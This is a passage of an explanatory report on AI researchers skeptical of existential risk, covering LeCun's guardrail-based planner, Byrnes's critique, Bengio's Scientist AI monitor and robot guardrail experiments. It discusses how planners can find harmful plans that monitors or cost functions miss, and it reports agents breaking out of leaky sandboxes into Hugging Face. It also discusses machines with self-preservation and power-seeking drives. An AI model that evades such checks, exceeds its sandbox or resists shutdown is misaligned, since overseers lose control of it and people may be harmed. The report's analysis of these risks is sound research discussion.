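# Leading deep learning researchers who remained skeptical of AI existential risk after ChatGPT

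## The researchers who stayed unconvinced and the case they reject

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which neural networks, made of layers of simple computing units, learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Nearly all of today's AI uses it, including the large language models behind chatbots. These models learn to predict the next piece of text, and developers then usually train them further to follow instructions and solve problems. OpenAI released one to the public as ChatGPT in November 2022. Within months, two of the founders of deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, were warning that AI could destroy humanity.

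Their warnings concern existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Permanent rule by machines would count even if everyone survived.

Other researchers of comparable standing rejected the warnings and still did in late 2026. Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Michael I. Jordan are the best known. In this report, "skeptics" are prominent machine learning researchers like them, who reject existential risk from AI or discount it heavily. They may still worry about other harms from AI, as Ng does about bias, lost jobs and concentrated power.

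### The argument in four premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave the argument for worry one of its most careful statements. He wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the subject, and he used six premises. Four of them, simplified, carry most of the weight:

1. Capability: AI systems will come to exceed human ability at the tasks that bring power in the modern world, such as science, strategy, engineering and persuasion.
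2. Goals: some of these systems may pursue goals that their makers did not intend.
3. Power: such goals give a system reason to gain and keep power, because power helps with almost any goal.
4. Correction: people may fail to fix the problem while they still can.

Capability in Carlsmith's sense includes both skill and the ability to make and carry out plans, using a model of the world accurate enough to represent what the system would gain from power over people. A chess program can beat every human player without being a threat, because it has no model of anything beyond the board.

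The goals premise rests on how developers build these systems. They adjust a neural network until its behavior looks right on the cases they try, rather than writing a goal into it, and the same good behavior on those cases may fit several different goals. In Carlsmith's version, it will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that sometimes would but still look attractive enough to deploy.

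The power premise does not require malice or ambition. A system with a dull goal, say maximizing a company's sales, would do better with more money and computers, and worse if someone switched it off. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread. A capable system with a reason to stay in control would work against the people trying to stop it.

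The remaining issue is correction. Carlsmith separates two stages. In the first, systems seek power in ways that cause damage on the order of a trillion dollars. In the second, the losses add up until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost control. People may have time between the two stages to notice and respond, and much of the dispute is about whether they would use it.

Each premise is conditional on the ones before it, so the probabilities multiply. Carlsmith arrived at a roughly 5 percent chance of such a catastrophe by 2070, and in May 2022 he raised that to more than 10 percent. He called the estimate subjective and highly unstable.

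The multiplication also shows roughly how far apart the two camps are. Hinton has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Someone who gave all four premises equal weight would reach that range by thinking each about 56 to 67 percent likely. Ng told a US Senate forum in December 2023 that the odds were about one in 10 million over a century, according to Constantin (2026) in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*. To reach that number, one would have to put every premise below 2 percent, or be almost certain that at least one is false. The comparison is rough because both men's figures cover every way AI might cause extinction, including deliberate misuse, and may not cover the same period, but the gap is too large for small adjustments to close.

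Carlsmith's final premise is that losing control in this way would be an existential catastrophe. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also lists this as a separate claim. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (the training of systems by reward), does not take it for granted, though it seems too obvious to need stating and the four-premise version assumes it.

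### How the field divided

The first public division came in March 2023. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, as Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Bengio signed the letter, and although Hinton did not, he left Google at the start of May to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

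On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. Its signatories asked the world to make "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Hinton and Bengio among them, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and the researchers who wrote the standard textbook on AI. It also noted that no leader from Meta had signed. LeCun was then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Joelle Pineau, another skeptic, ran its research laboratory.

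Employer does not explain much of the split, since Ng and Jordan took much the same view as LeCun without his tie to Meta. Ng replied to the Statement a week later in his newsletter, The Batch. In the letter that opens *Bengio, Too, is Anxious About AI*, he expressed respect for Hinton and Bengio but said he struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk for our extinction."

The Statement was short enough that people who agreed on little else could sign it. It contains no probability, date or policy. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, who signed it, told Fortune (2026) that the odds of extinction are "not zero" and that anything more exact would be a guess. A signature therefore shows that someone took the risk seriously in 2023, but not that they thought extinction was likely.

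Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, for their work on deep learning, but they drew different conclusions as language models improved. Hinton had long assumed that brains learn better than digital networks. In early 2023 he decided that the networks have an advantage, because many identical copies can each learn something different and then share it. Bengio cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI from decades or even centuries to between five and twenty years. LeCun concluded that predicting text would never produce human-level intelligence, and that the machines that do reach it will remain controllable because they will pursue objectives their designers build in.

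Three years later their views had changed, but not in the same way. In an interview covered by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, Bengio warned of machines with their own "preservation goals" and said that even a 1 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable. Yet in January 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because research at his nonprofit, LawZero, pointed to a technical solution. This brings him closer to LeCun than the headlines suggest, since both now think that a differently built AI could be safe. But Forlini (2026) observed in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned.

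### Who the skeptics are

Many of the skeptics' recent statements date from the autumn of 2026, when journalists sought their views after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. Coxon's resignation post accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives, and it had drawn more than 110 million views when Axios wrote about it. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent.

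Jordan answered in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview by Cerf (2026) in the French newspaper *Libération*. LeCun spoke to Forlini and then to reporters in Seoul, including 박 (2026), who wrote *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. Fei-Fei Li had spoken to Bloomberg in August, before the resignation, and the Chinese article *AI越来越强，人却越来越怕* (小小, 2026) recounts what she said. She has since become chief scientist of the chipmaker AMD, according to *'Godmother of AI' once said weaponizing AI went against her principles* (Gioino, 2026). *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeats a remark Chollet made in 2024.

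| Researcher | Who | Premise rejected | Dated statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Turing laureate; formerly at Meta, now at his own company, AMI Labs | Goals, power and correction; also capability, for language models | October 12, 2026, reported by 박: AI taking over the world is science fiction |
| Andrew Ng | Helped start Google Brain and Coursera | Mainly correction | September 17, 2026, reported by Constantin: extinction warnings are "much more science fiction than science" |
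| Michael I. Jordan | Machine learning pioneer; emeritus at Berkeley, now at Inria in Paris | Capability | October 4, 2026, to Cerf: no step in Hinton's argument for superintelligence is credible |
| Fei-Fei Li | Creator of the ImageNet picture collection; co-founder of World Labs | None directly; objects to the talk | August 2026, reported by 小小: extinction narratives distract from real policy work |
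| François Chollet | Creator of the Keras programming library and the ARC tests | Capability, for language models alone | 2024, repeated by Afifi-Sabet in October 2026: OpenAI set back progress toward general AI by five to ten years |
| Kyunghyun Cho | New York University professor; worked with Bengio on machine translation | None directly; objects to the talk | June 2023: extinction fears distract from the real benefits and harms of present AI |
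| Joelle Pineau | Former head of AI research at Meta; joined Cohere in 2025 | None directly; objects to the talk | 2023: treating extinction as an infinite cost rules out rational discussion of anything else |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | Co-inventor of the LSTM, a network widely used for speech and text before ChatGPT | Power | May 2023: nuclear bombs are a much greater worry than AI |

The rows are not equally strong evidence of skepticism. LeCun, Ng and Jordan plainly reject the argument, as did Schmidhuber in an older statement. The views of Cho, Pineau and Schmidhuber date from 2023 and are poor evidence of what they think after three years of rapid progress. Chollet's remark is about the best route to general AI, and a person could agree with it and still fear general AI. Li objects to the way Silicon Valley talks and to the concentration of power there, and she prefers rules on uses of AI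 to rules on models.

Sutton does not fit any row of this table. He shared the 2024 Turing Award with Andrew Barto, who signed the Statement. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that humanity has no single authority able to stop AI, that researchers will work out how intelligence functions and go on past the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will in time gain resources and power. These claims are close to the capability and power premises, and they are more pessimistic about human control than most skeptics would accept. But Sutton disputes Carlsmith's final premise, that losing control would be a catastrophe. He thinks people may regard such machines as their offspring and welcome the succession. Neither he nor LeCun is alarmed, but they disagree almost completely about what will happen, so grouping them together would be misleading.

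### Four claims that often run together

LeCun offered reporters in Seoul several kinds of reassurance about AI. He said that present AI is not smart enough to control humanity, that developers can fine-tune language models to avoid dangerous answers, that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jets, and that progress is too gradual for an all-powerful machine to appear suddenly. These claims are easy to treat as a single argument, but they do not depend on one another, and different evidence bears on each.

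Some of their objections are about how far off the danger is. In 2015 Ng compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and a person can hold that view while accepting all four premises for some later century. The view is reassuring only while the danger remains distant. LeCun told 박 that today's AI mostly replays what people already know, but he made an exception for mathematics and software. That exception is large because AI research depends on software, and Axios listed AI's growing ability to speed up that research among the past year's leaps.

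Progress in AI is less likely to refute a claim about design, which is meant to be true however capable the machines become. On this view, danger comes from building AI badly, and engineers can build it well. LeCun and Jordan both interpreted the events of July 2026 this way, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. LeCun told Forlini that the agents did what people had asked of them and that the "sandboxes," the sealed environments meant to contain them, were leaky. He called such incidents "totally preventable." That may be true, but the correction premise is about whether people *will* prevent such failures, and LeCun also thinks that many AI laboratories do not understand cybersecurity. If he is right about the laboratories, that is a reason for more concern, at least while they are the ones building the machines.

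Several skeptics also argue that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and that people who expect one are projecting human nature onto machines. Schmidhuber allows for machines that set their own goals and far surpass us, but he expects them to be interested mainly in one another and in the resources of space, with little reason to fight humans over the Earth. This argument about motive is easy to confuse with the argument that AI can be designed to be safe, because both conclude that machines will be harmless. But safety by design depends on builders taking care, whereas machines that naturally lack the motive to dominate would be safe even if their builders were careless.

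Finally, many skeptics argue that talk of extinction does harm. Jordan told Cerf that the subject is fine as background science fiction but "very, very harmful" to technology and young people once it dominates. LeCun thinks it frightens the public needlessly, and Ng suspects the industry of stoking fear to win publicity and shape regulation. But a warning can be harmful or self-interested and still be correct, so evidence of harm or self-interest does not bear on how likely extinction is.

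## LeCun's objective-driven design and the claim that it is controllable by construction

When LeCun says that engineers can build safe AI, he is referring to a specific design other than a language model. LeCun (2022) described it in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, five months before ChatGPT appeared, and later named the approach objective-driven AI. The machine chooses its actions by searching for the plan with the lowest predicted cost, and its designers decide what counts as a cost. If they assign a high cost to harm, the search should reject harmful plans in the same way that it rejects useless ones.

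LeCun's claim challenges the premise in Carlsmith's argument that some systems may pursue goals their makers did not intend. In LeCun's design, the makers write down the goals and the machine acts by pursuing them. The claim is strong, though how strong depends on how much else has to go right for the written goals to control the machine's behavior.

### The parts of the machine

In LeCun's design, a robot that clears a dinner table would have a perception module that turns camera images into an estimate of the room's current state: a stack of plates, a glass near the edge, a child reaching for a fork. Its world model predicts how the situation will change, including in response to the robot's own actions. The actor proposes sequences of actions, and the world model predicts their results. A short-term memory stores past, present and predicted states, along with the cost of each.

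LeCun wants the world model to be a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, a network that predicts an abstract representation of what comes next instead of the raw image. The robot needs to predict that the glass will fall, but not the shape of every splash.

The cost module turns each state into a single number, which LeCun compares to discomfort, and the robot acts to keep that number low over time. Part of the number comes from the intrinsic cost, which the designers write in advance and learning cannot alter. For example, LeCun says that running low on power, coming close to fire and "wielding dangerous tools" should feel bad to the robot, while praise from people, or the sight of their joy, should feel good. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) also lists violating hard-coded behavioral constraints as a source of discomfort, the closest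 the original design comes to a rule against doing harm.

The rest of the number comes from the critic, which is trained to estimate how much intrinsic cost lies ahead, so that the robot can avoid trouble without simulating every step that leads to it. In training, the system takes an old state from memory, looks up the intrinsic cost that followed some time later, and adjusts the critic's estimate toward that figure.

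Finally, the configurator prepares all the other modules for the task at hand. It sets subgoals, and it also sets the weights in the cost function:

C(s) = Σᵢ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + Σⱼ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

Here, s is a state, the IC terms are the fixed intrinsic costs, the TC terms are the critic's learned estimates, and u and v are the weights the configurator chooses.

A guardrail whose weight is zero has no effect, even if its formula is unchanged, so a fixed intrinsic cost stays fixed only as long as the configurator does not change the weights. LeCun warned that letting the configurator adjust the intrinsic cost in complicated ways could make the machine's basic drives hard to control, including the terms that serve as safety guardrails, and he suggested limiting flexible adjustments to the critic. But the guardrails still depend on the configurator, which he called "the most mysterious" part of the proposal,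 and he left open how it would learn to break a task into subgoals.

### Planning, and acting without a plan

To plan, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the states that would follow, and the cost module adds up C over those states. The actor then revises the sequence repeatedly until the total is low. The robot carries out the first action or the first few, observes the room again and makes a new plan. Control engineers have used this procedure, called model predictive control, for decades. In LeCun's version, the machine learns its world model and part of its cost function from experience.

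Planning this way is slow, and the single world model can be used for only one demanding task at a time, so LeCun's design includes a second way to act. Once the machine has planned something often enough, it trains a network, called a policy, to imitate those plans by choosing an action directly from the state. LeCun compares the two modes to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's fast and slow thinking.

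The fast mode runs without the world model or the cost module, so the guardrails influence it only through the plans it learned to copy. In a situation those plans never covered, nothing checks the action before the robot takes it. Unless a designer also runs the check on fast actions and accepts the delay, any guarantee LeCun's design offers covers only the slow mode.

### How the fixed cost became a guardrail

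LeCun's 2022 proposal was mainly about how machines could learn as efficiently as animals do. Safety was a small part of it, though he wanted the intrinsic cost fixed to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors." In July 2023, he put safety in the subtitle of a talk at MIT, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2023), which presented systems that can learn, reason and plan "yet are steerable and safe."

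By March 2024 he had given the safety mechanism a name and a place of its own. Speaking at Harvard under the same title, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, separated the task objective, which measures how far the machine is from its goal, from the guardrail objectives, which are fixed terms meant to rule out harm. Written as a formula, the machine chooses the actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on that minimize

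K(sₙ) + Σₜ G(sₜ), where sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ)

K is the task cost, G is the guardrail cost, Pred is the world model and sₙ is the state at the end of the plan. The task cost applies only to that final state, but the guardrail cost applies to every state along the way, so a plan cannot pass by doing damage partway through and repairing it afterward. LeCun told his audience that such systems would be safe "by design, not by fine-tuning," and that guardrails could make them "safe by construction."

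It is easy to see the appeal. Someone who wants a language model to misbehave can try thousands of phrasings until one of them gets past its training. In an objective-driven machine, a request from a user changes only K. No choice of words alters G, and the search rejects a plan with high predicted harm however badly the user wants it. (With a plain sum, a large enough task cost could outweigh a guardrail, so a careful designer would give the guardrails very heavy weights or treat them as hard limits.)

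LeCun made the claim most forcefully in February 2026. Bengio had argued at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi that AI systems should make predictions without having any goals, like an idealized scientist. In a post quoted at length in the blog entry *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom*, LeCun rejected the whole premise. He argued that no system can do anything useful without an objective. He agreed with Bengio that language models are "intrinsically unsafe," but said this was because "they don't have any objectives and merely emulate the humans" who wrote their training text. He recommended building systems that can do nothing except fulfill the goals people give them, and that *must* respect the guardrails.

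The remark about language models concerns how they run. Developers do train them toward objectives, but the running program has no explicit objective to check each action against. LeCun seems to accept that language models can carry out a task, since he thinks OpenAI's agents were doing what people asked when they broke into Hugging Face. But he argues that nothing in such a system guarantees that it will stay within bounds.

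Bengio would accept that point but describe the fault differently. The World Economic Forum (2026) quoted him comparing deep learning to raising a baby tiger without knowing what it will grow into, and complaining that AIs have "goals that we did not put in." Both men think that training gives people too little control over what a language model pursues. LeCun wants to address this by specifying the goal in full, while Bengio wants to build a system without one.

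### Three plans for clearing the table

The word "must" in LeCun's post is accurate in the sense that the planner must respect the guardrails as it calculates them from its predictions. Suppose the table-clearing robot has three plans. In plan A, it carries all the plates past the child in one tall stack, and the world model fails to predict that the stack will topple. In plan B, it makes several trips. In plan C, it sweeps everything onto the floor, and the world model correctly predicts flying glass.

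| Plan | Task cost | Predicted harm | Actual harm | Total the planner calculates | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one tall stack | 1 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| B: several trips | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| C: sweep to the floor | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The guardrail stops the planner from choosing plan C, which has the lowest task cost. The planner then picks A, which is actually the worst of the three. A stricter guardrail would not help. If the designers multiply the harm penalty by 100, plan A still scores 1 because its predicted harm is zero. If they forbid any plan with predicted harm above zero, A and B both pass, and the planner picks A because it has the lower task cost. Both changes act only on predicted harm, so neither stops the planner from choosing a plan that hurts the child.

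Even if a good world model seldom makes such a mistake, the planner may find the plans where it does. It searches for plans that score well on its objectives, and a harmful plan can score well when the model misses the harm. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of the field by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), notes that optimization can favor actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose the world model misses the harm in only 1 percent of harmful plans, and the planner considers 500 harmful plans that would each score better than the best safe plan if their harm were missed. If the oversights are independent, the chance that the model misses the harm in at least one of them is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent. Real oversights would cluster, so the figure is only an illustration, but it suggests that a more thorough planner needs a more accurate world model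 to stay as safe as before.

Information about a harm can also be missing before the world model makes any prediction. For example, a camera image of a pan may not show that the pan is hot. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) showed that controllers that check for safety inside a world model can behave unsafely when the model's internal state lacks the information a safety constraint depends on. JEPA has the advantage of discarding irrelevant detail, but a detail that is irrelevant to finishing a task may be essential for safety.

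In his 2024 slides, LeCun lists "planning with inaccurate world models" among the problems still to solve, and mentions planning for the worst case instead of the average one. That would solve the problem in the dinner table example. If the world model predicted that the harm from plan A could lie anywhere between 0 and 10, a worst-case planner would score plan A as 11 and choose B. But this requires a machine that can identify where its own predictions are poor, and a fixed cost function can't provide that ability.

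### Byrnes's objection: what goes in the intrinsic cost?

The example so far assumes that the guardrail would recognize any harm the world model predicted. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, challenged that assumption in 2023. His views are closer to LeCun's than most critics' are, because he also expects advanced AI to have separate parts for predicting and valuing, roughly as the brain does. He asked what anyone would write in the intrinsic cost.

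The 2022 paper offers a few phrases, such as finding praise rewarding or "perceiving joy in nearby humans." Byrnes tried to turn them into something an engineer could build. People would watch video of the robot at work and score how pleased the humans in the video seemed. Engineers would train a network to predict those scores, freeze it and install it in the cost module. If the machine then strapped people into beds and kept them on heroin drips, and they thanked it over and over in their delirium, the frozen network might rate the scene very highly. Byrnes used the example to show how many terrible situations would satisfy the phrase about joy, not as a forecast, and freezing the network would not exclude them.

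Adding the heroin case to the training videos with a low score could fix that case. Byrnes's deeper worry is that the machine will keep finding new ones, because its planner searches for low cost. Tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image can fool an image classifier, but there a person or an attacking program searches for the changes. In LeCun's design the machine would be searching for weaknesses in its own cost function, without any intention to cheat. Byrnes imagined it discovering that home-made films with a certain texture get better scores from the frozen network than real people ever do, which would make the films an excellent solution by the machine's own measure.

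The critic can fail in the same way even if the intrinsic cost is perfect. It learns from states the machine has encountered or imagined and the costs that followed them. A machine capable of inventing new technology will consider plans that lead to situations unlike any of those. Suppose the dinner-table robot simulates ten steps ahead, and the harm from plan A arrives at step fifty. Only the critic can predict that harm. If nothing similar has happened before, the critic may return an estimate of zero, and the planner will choose A without applying the cost module's flawless definition of harm to what happens at step fifty.

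Fixing the cost while the rest of the system learns creates a further difficulty. The intrinsic cost receives its input from the perception module and the world model, in whatever internal representation those networks have developed. If the representation of a person in pain changes as the world model improves, the old cost function may no longer detect it. The designers could freeze the world model as well, but then the machine would stop learning about the world, which was the purpose of the architecture. Or they could revise the cost function with each new version, but then the machine's safety would depend on the quality of the revisions.

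Byrnes also pointed out that some of LeCun's suggested drives, such as hunger and curiosity, would give a machine reasons to gather resources and stay switched on, which safety researchers call instrumental convergence. He does not think the problem is hopeless. Most people care about other people, so some mechanism in the brain must produce that concern, and Byrnes spends much of his working time trying to identify it. But he argued that someone proposing to engineer a new intelligent species should work out how to make it care about humans before going further, and that LeCun had given the matter only a few sentence fragments.

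That description of the 2022 paper is fair, though a little harsh, since LeCun presented the paper as a vision and listed many gaps. The objection still applies to his stronger claim in 2024 that the design is "safe by construction." That claim is about a finished machine, so supporting it requires the missing cost function.

### LeCun's answers

LeCun's main answer to such worries is that nobody gets a design right on the first attempt. His 2024 slides describe the solution to the alignment problem, making AI pursue what people intend, as "trial and error and testing in sand-boxed systems." In remarks collected in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*, he compares the work to the long effort of making cars and airplanes reliable. He argues that getting it slightly wrong may hurt some people but will not wipe out humanity, and that it is "extremely premature" to call the problem unsolvable when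 nobody has even a half-credible design to examine.

This argument is persuasive for the dinner table example, where the stack topples in a test kitchen, the engineers correct the world model, and the next robot makes several trips. It is less persuasive for the failures that worry Byrnes, which appear when a capable machine encounters situations the test did not include. The sandbox also has to contain the machine, and LeCun himself described the sandboxes around OpenAI's agents as leaky.

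Trial and error is also hard to reconcile with LeCun's requirement, in his original 2022 design, that the intrinsic cost be closed to learning and to "external modifications." This protects the guardrails from an attacker or from the machine itself, but it also stops engineers from repairing a bad guardrail in a machine that is already running. They would have to correct the mistake in the next version and withdraw the old one, which is routine for a kitchen robot but might not be for a system that many people depend on.

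Another answer is to keep the guardrails simple, as they are in most of LeCun's examples. Engineers can make a robot avoid fire or limit the force in its arm without a theory of human values. Simple physical limits like these are easy to state and test, and they would prevent many accidents. But they don't cover harm that involves no unusual force or heat, such as a machine defrauding a pensioner by email.

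In his 2024 slides, LeCun tries to close this gap by placing guardrails at every level of planning. In his example of a trip from his office at New York University to Paris, the machine plans at the top level to reach an airport and take a flight, below that to find a taxi, and below that how to get down to the street. A guardrail at the bottom level can keep it from walking into people. A guardrail higher up would have to keep it from stealing the taxi, which requires an abstract representation of ownership and a cost function that uses it correctly. The higher-level guardrails are therefore no longer simple, and Byrnes's question applies to them too.

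LeCun's most interesting answer is an analogy with law. He told his Harvard audience that people already have long experience of setting objectives for "human and superhuman entities," because they do this when they make laws. He presumably meant companies and other organizations by superhuman entities, since they can do things that no individual can. Laws constrain them fairly well, even though no legislature has written down all human values.

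But companies also hire people to find loopholes in the law, much as a planner finds a plan whose harm the guardrails don't detect. Legislators respond by amending the law and courts by interpreting it according to its purpose, but both remedies require someone to notice the loophole and have the power to close it. People also mostly share the law's aims, and would not commit murder even if a drafting error made it legal. An objective-driven machine has only its guardrails to keep it from causing harm. The analogy therefore supports LeCun's view that imperfect rules can be useful, but it gives little support to the idea that rules alone make an agent safe.

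### Bengio's alternative: a predictor without goals

Bengio would rather leave out the cost function. His *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025) presented a research program called Scientist AI, which aims to separate understanding the world from having preferences about it. He observed that the laws of physics can be used to make predictions but contain no preference among outcomes. Similarly, a suitably trained network could use evidence to estimate the probability that a statement is true, without preferring either answer.

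Ordinary training on human text teaches a network what people would say, including when they are mistaken or lying, so it does not produce such a predictor. Bengio proposes first transforming the training data so that verified facts appear in one syntax and things people merely claimed appear in another. For example, the data might mark "the bridge is safe" as a fact only where somebody has established it, and elsewhere record that an engineer said the bridge was safe. A user who wants the truth asks in the syntax for facts. Bengio expects that such a system may withhold some of what it knows but will not lie.

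A machine that only answers questions cannot clear a table, so Bengio (2025), in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, suggested using the predictor to monitor other AI systems that do act. In the example of the three plans, an ordinary agent proposes plan A, and before the agent acts, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the plan will injure someone. If the Scientist AI has seen few tall stacks of plates, it might estimate 20 percent. If the threshold is 1 percent, for example, the monitor blocks plan A and the agent must propose another plan, such as plan B, which the monitor allows.

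LeCun's reply, that nothing useful happens without an objective, does not fully answer Bengio's proposal, because the supervised agent has an objective and so the system as a whole has one. LeCun's own design also includes a part that predicts without pursuing a goal, the world model. The cost module holds the preferences, and the actor searches for ways to satisfy them. The two designs differ in how they judge harm. LeCun's planner applies a formula that the designers fixed in advance, whereas Bengio's monitor would assess harm and report the uncertainty of its assessment.

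That gives Bengio's design an advantage when the predictor is uncertain about a plan's danger, but not when it is confidently wrong. An agent that tries enough plans against a Scientist AI will eventually propose one whose danger the Scientist AI underestimates, for the same reason that LeCun's planner finds plan A. Someone also has to decide what counts as an injury and how much risk is acceptable. Bengio's design does not solve the problem, but it shifts it to where accurate uncertainty estimates can help.

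### What happened when researchers built guardrails

By late 2026, researchers had tested guardrails on small robots that plan with a JEPA. The guardrails worked well in simulation once the researchers added a margin for the world model's errors. Without the margin, the guardrails often failed, in the way the three-plan example predicts.

Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, started from LeWorldModel, a JEPA that LeCun helped develop, and gave simulated robots tasks that each had a limit. In one, an arm had to carry a cube to a target while keeping its gripper below 9 centimeters. In another, two arms had to move a rope around an obstacle. In the simplest, a jointed arm had to keep one joint within a certain range of angles. The planner received only images, and a separate network used the predicted states to estimate whether the robot was about to break the limit.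 The table gives the share of runs in which the robot stayed within it.

| Task | No limit in the planner | Limit on predicted states | Limit plus error margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jointed arm | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Cube | 0% | 25% to 31% | 94% |
| Rope | 54% | 69% to 78% | 100% |

The middle column is the closest to LeCun's formula as he usually presents it. Limiting the robot's predicted movements was enough on the jointed arm, presumably because the world model predicted that movement well. On the cube task, the robot tended to lift too high, and with the same kind of limit it still broke the rule in roughly seven runs out of ten. The planner satisfied its guardrail whenever it found a plan that was predicted to stay low enough.

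Nath and colleagues set the margins with a statistical method called conformal prediction. They ran the world model on recorded examples it had not trained on, measured its prediction errors, and chose a margin wide enough to cover nearly all of them. The planner then had to keep every state within the margin safe, not just the predicted one. This kind of worst-case planning would reject plan A, and it added little computing time.

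*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for parking, using the same world model. A simulated car and a simulated truck with a trailer had to park in tight spaces without hitting anything, and the truck also had to avoid folding against its trailer. One version of the planner had a guardrail much like LeCun's. A network predicted how close the vehicle would come to an obstacle, and the planner heavily penalized any plan that led to a predicted collision. Even so, 36.5 percent of the car's runs and 41.7 percent of the truck's were unsafe. In a photorealistic copy of a real parking lot, 12.5 percent of runs were unsafe.

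The full system combined error margins with a backup rule that let the vehicle begin a maneuver only if it could still come to a safe stop afterward. It parked successfully more often and had no unsafe runs in 288 trials. Zero failures is a strong result for parking, but if the trials were all alike, it would still be compatible with a true failure rate of about 1 percent.

This is encouraging for LeCun, because the planner's structure gave the researchers a definite place to put a safety check, and the check made a large, measurable difference. It is hard to intervene so directly in a language model. But the guarantee behind the margins holds only if new situations resemble the recorded examples, and a machine smarter than its makers would be valuable because it could handle situations unlike those examples. The guarantee that Kim and colleagues proved also covers only errors in predicting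 the vehicle's motion, so it assumes that the system has judged the obstacles correctly and that they stay still. Nath and colleagues ran their planner on physical robot arms, but without the safety limits.

Byrnes's question was also easy to answer in the experiments, because everyone agrees on what a collision is and a simulator can label thousands of them automatically. A truck is also safe once it stops, so the backup plan was always available. An AI that manages a hospital's drug supply cannot make itself harmless by stopping, and nobody has written code that determines when a patient has come to harm.

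## The claim that intelligence brings no drive to dominate

Guardrails stop a machine from doing harm when harm would help it reach its goal. LeCun also argues that machines will need less restraining than people expect, because intelligence does not make anything want power. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), an essay for a Scientific American blog, the neuroscientist Tony Zador and LeCun blamed the fear of an AI takeover on a habit of confusing intelligence with the desire for power. If they are right, the power premise in Carlsmith's argument is much weaker.

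### What evolution gave to people

Zador and LeCun define intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal. Under this definition, the goal has to come from something other than intelligence. In animals it came from natural selection, which gave even very simple creatures survival instincts. Our ancestors were also violent social primates, and intelligence helped them rise in the group and have more offspring. Intelligence and dominance therefore went together in human history, but Zador and LeCun think intelligence no more creates a drive to dominate than horns do. AI never went through natural selection, so its intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it.

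The Scientific American essay supports this with examples of other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, and add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

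LeCun developed that last point in a 2023 post. He predicted that humans will remain the "apex species" even when AI is smarter than they are, because that position belongs to whoever "sets the overall agenda." Politicians and business leaders often employ people smarter than themselves, and most of those employees don't want to replace the boss. He wrote that engineers will design AI to be like a brilliant staff member without the ambition.

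Many people who worry about AI agree that intelligence brings no drive to dominate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the best-known writers on the danger, defends what he calls the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal. But Tarsney (2025) explains in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that this also means intelligence does not guarantee concern for human welfare or an aversion to power. A machine could lack a drive to dominate and still be unsafe.

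The evidence from human society is also weaker than it looks. The smartest person in a government is only somewhat better at planning than the others, and has one body and the same hours in the day. The gap between humans and orangutans is probably a better guide to how a superintelligent machine would compare with us, and humans do control what happens to orangutans. People have cleared much of the orangutans' forest because they wanted timber and land for palm oil, without any wish to dominate orangutans.

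The analogy to a loyal staff member describes what engineers would like to build, but it gives little reason to think they will succeed. A few human employees try to take over even though their conscience, salary and fear of prison give them reasons not to.

### Fetching the coffee

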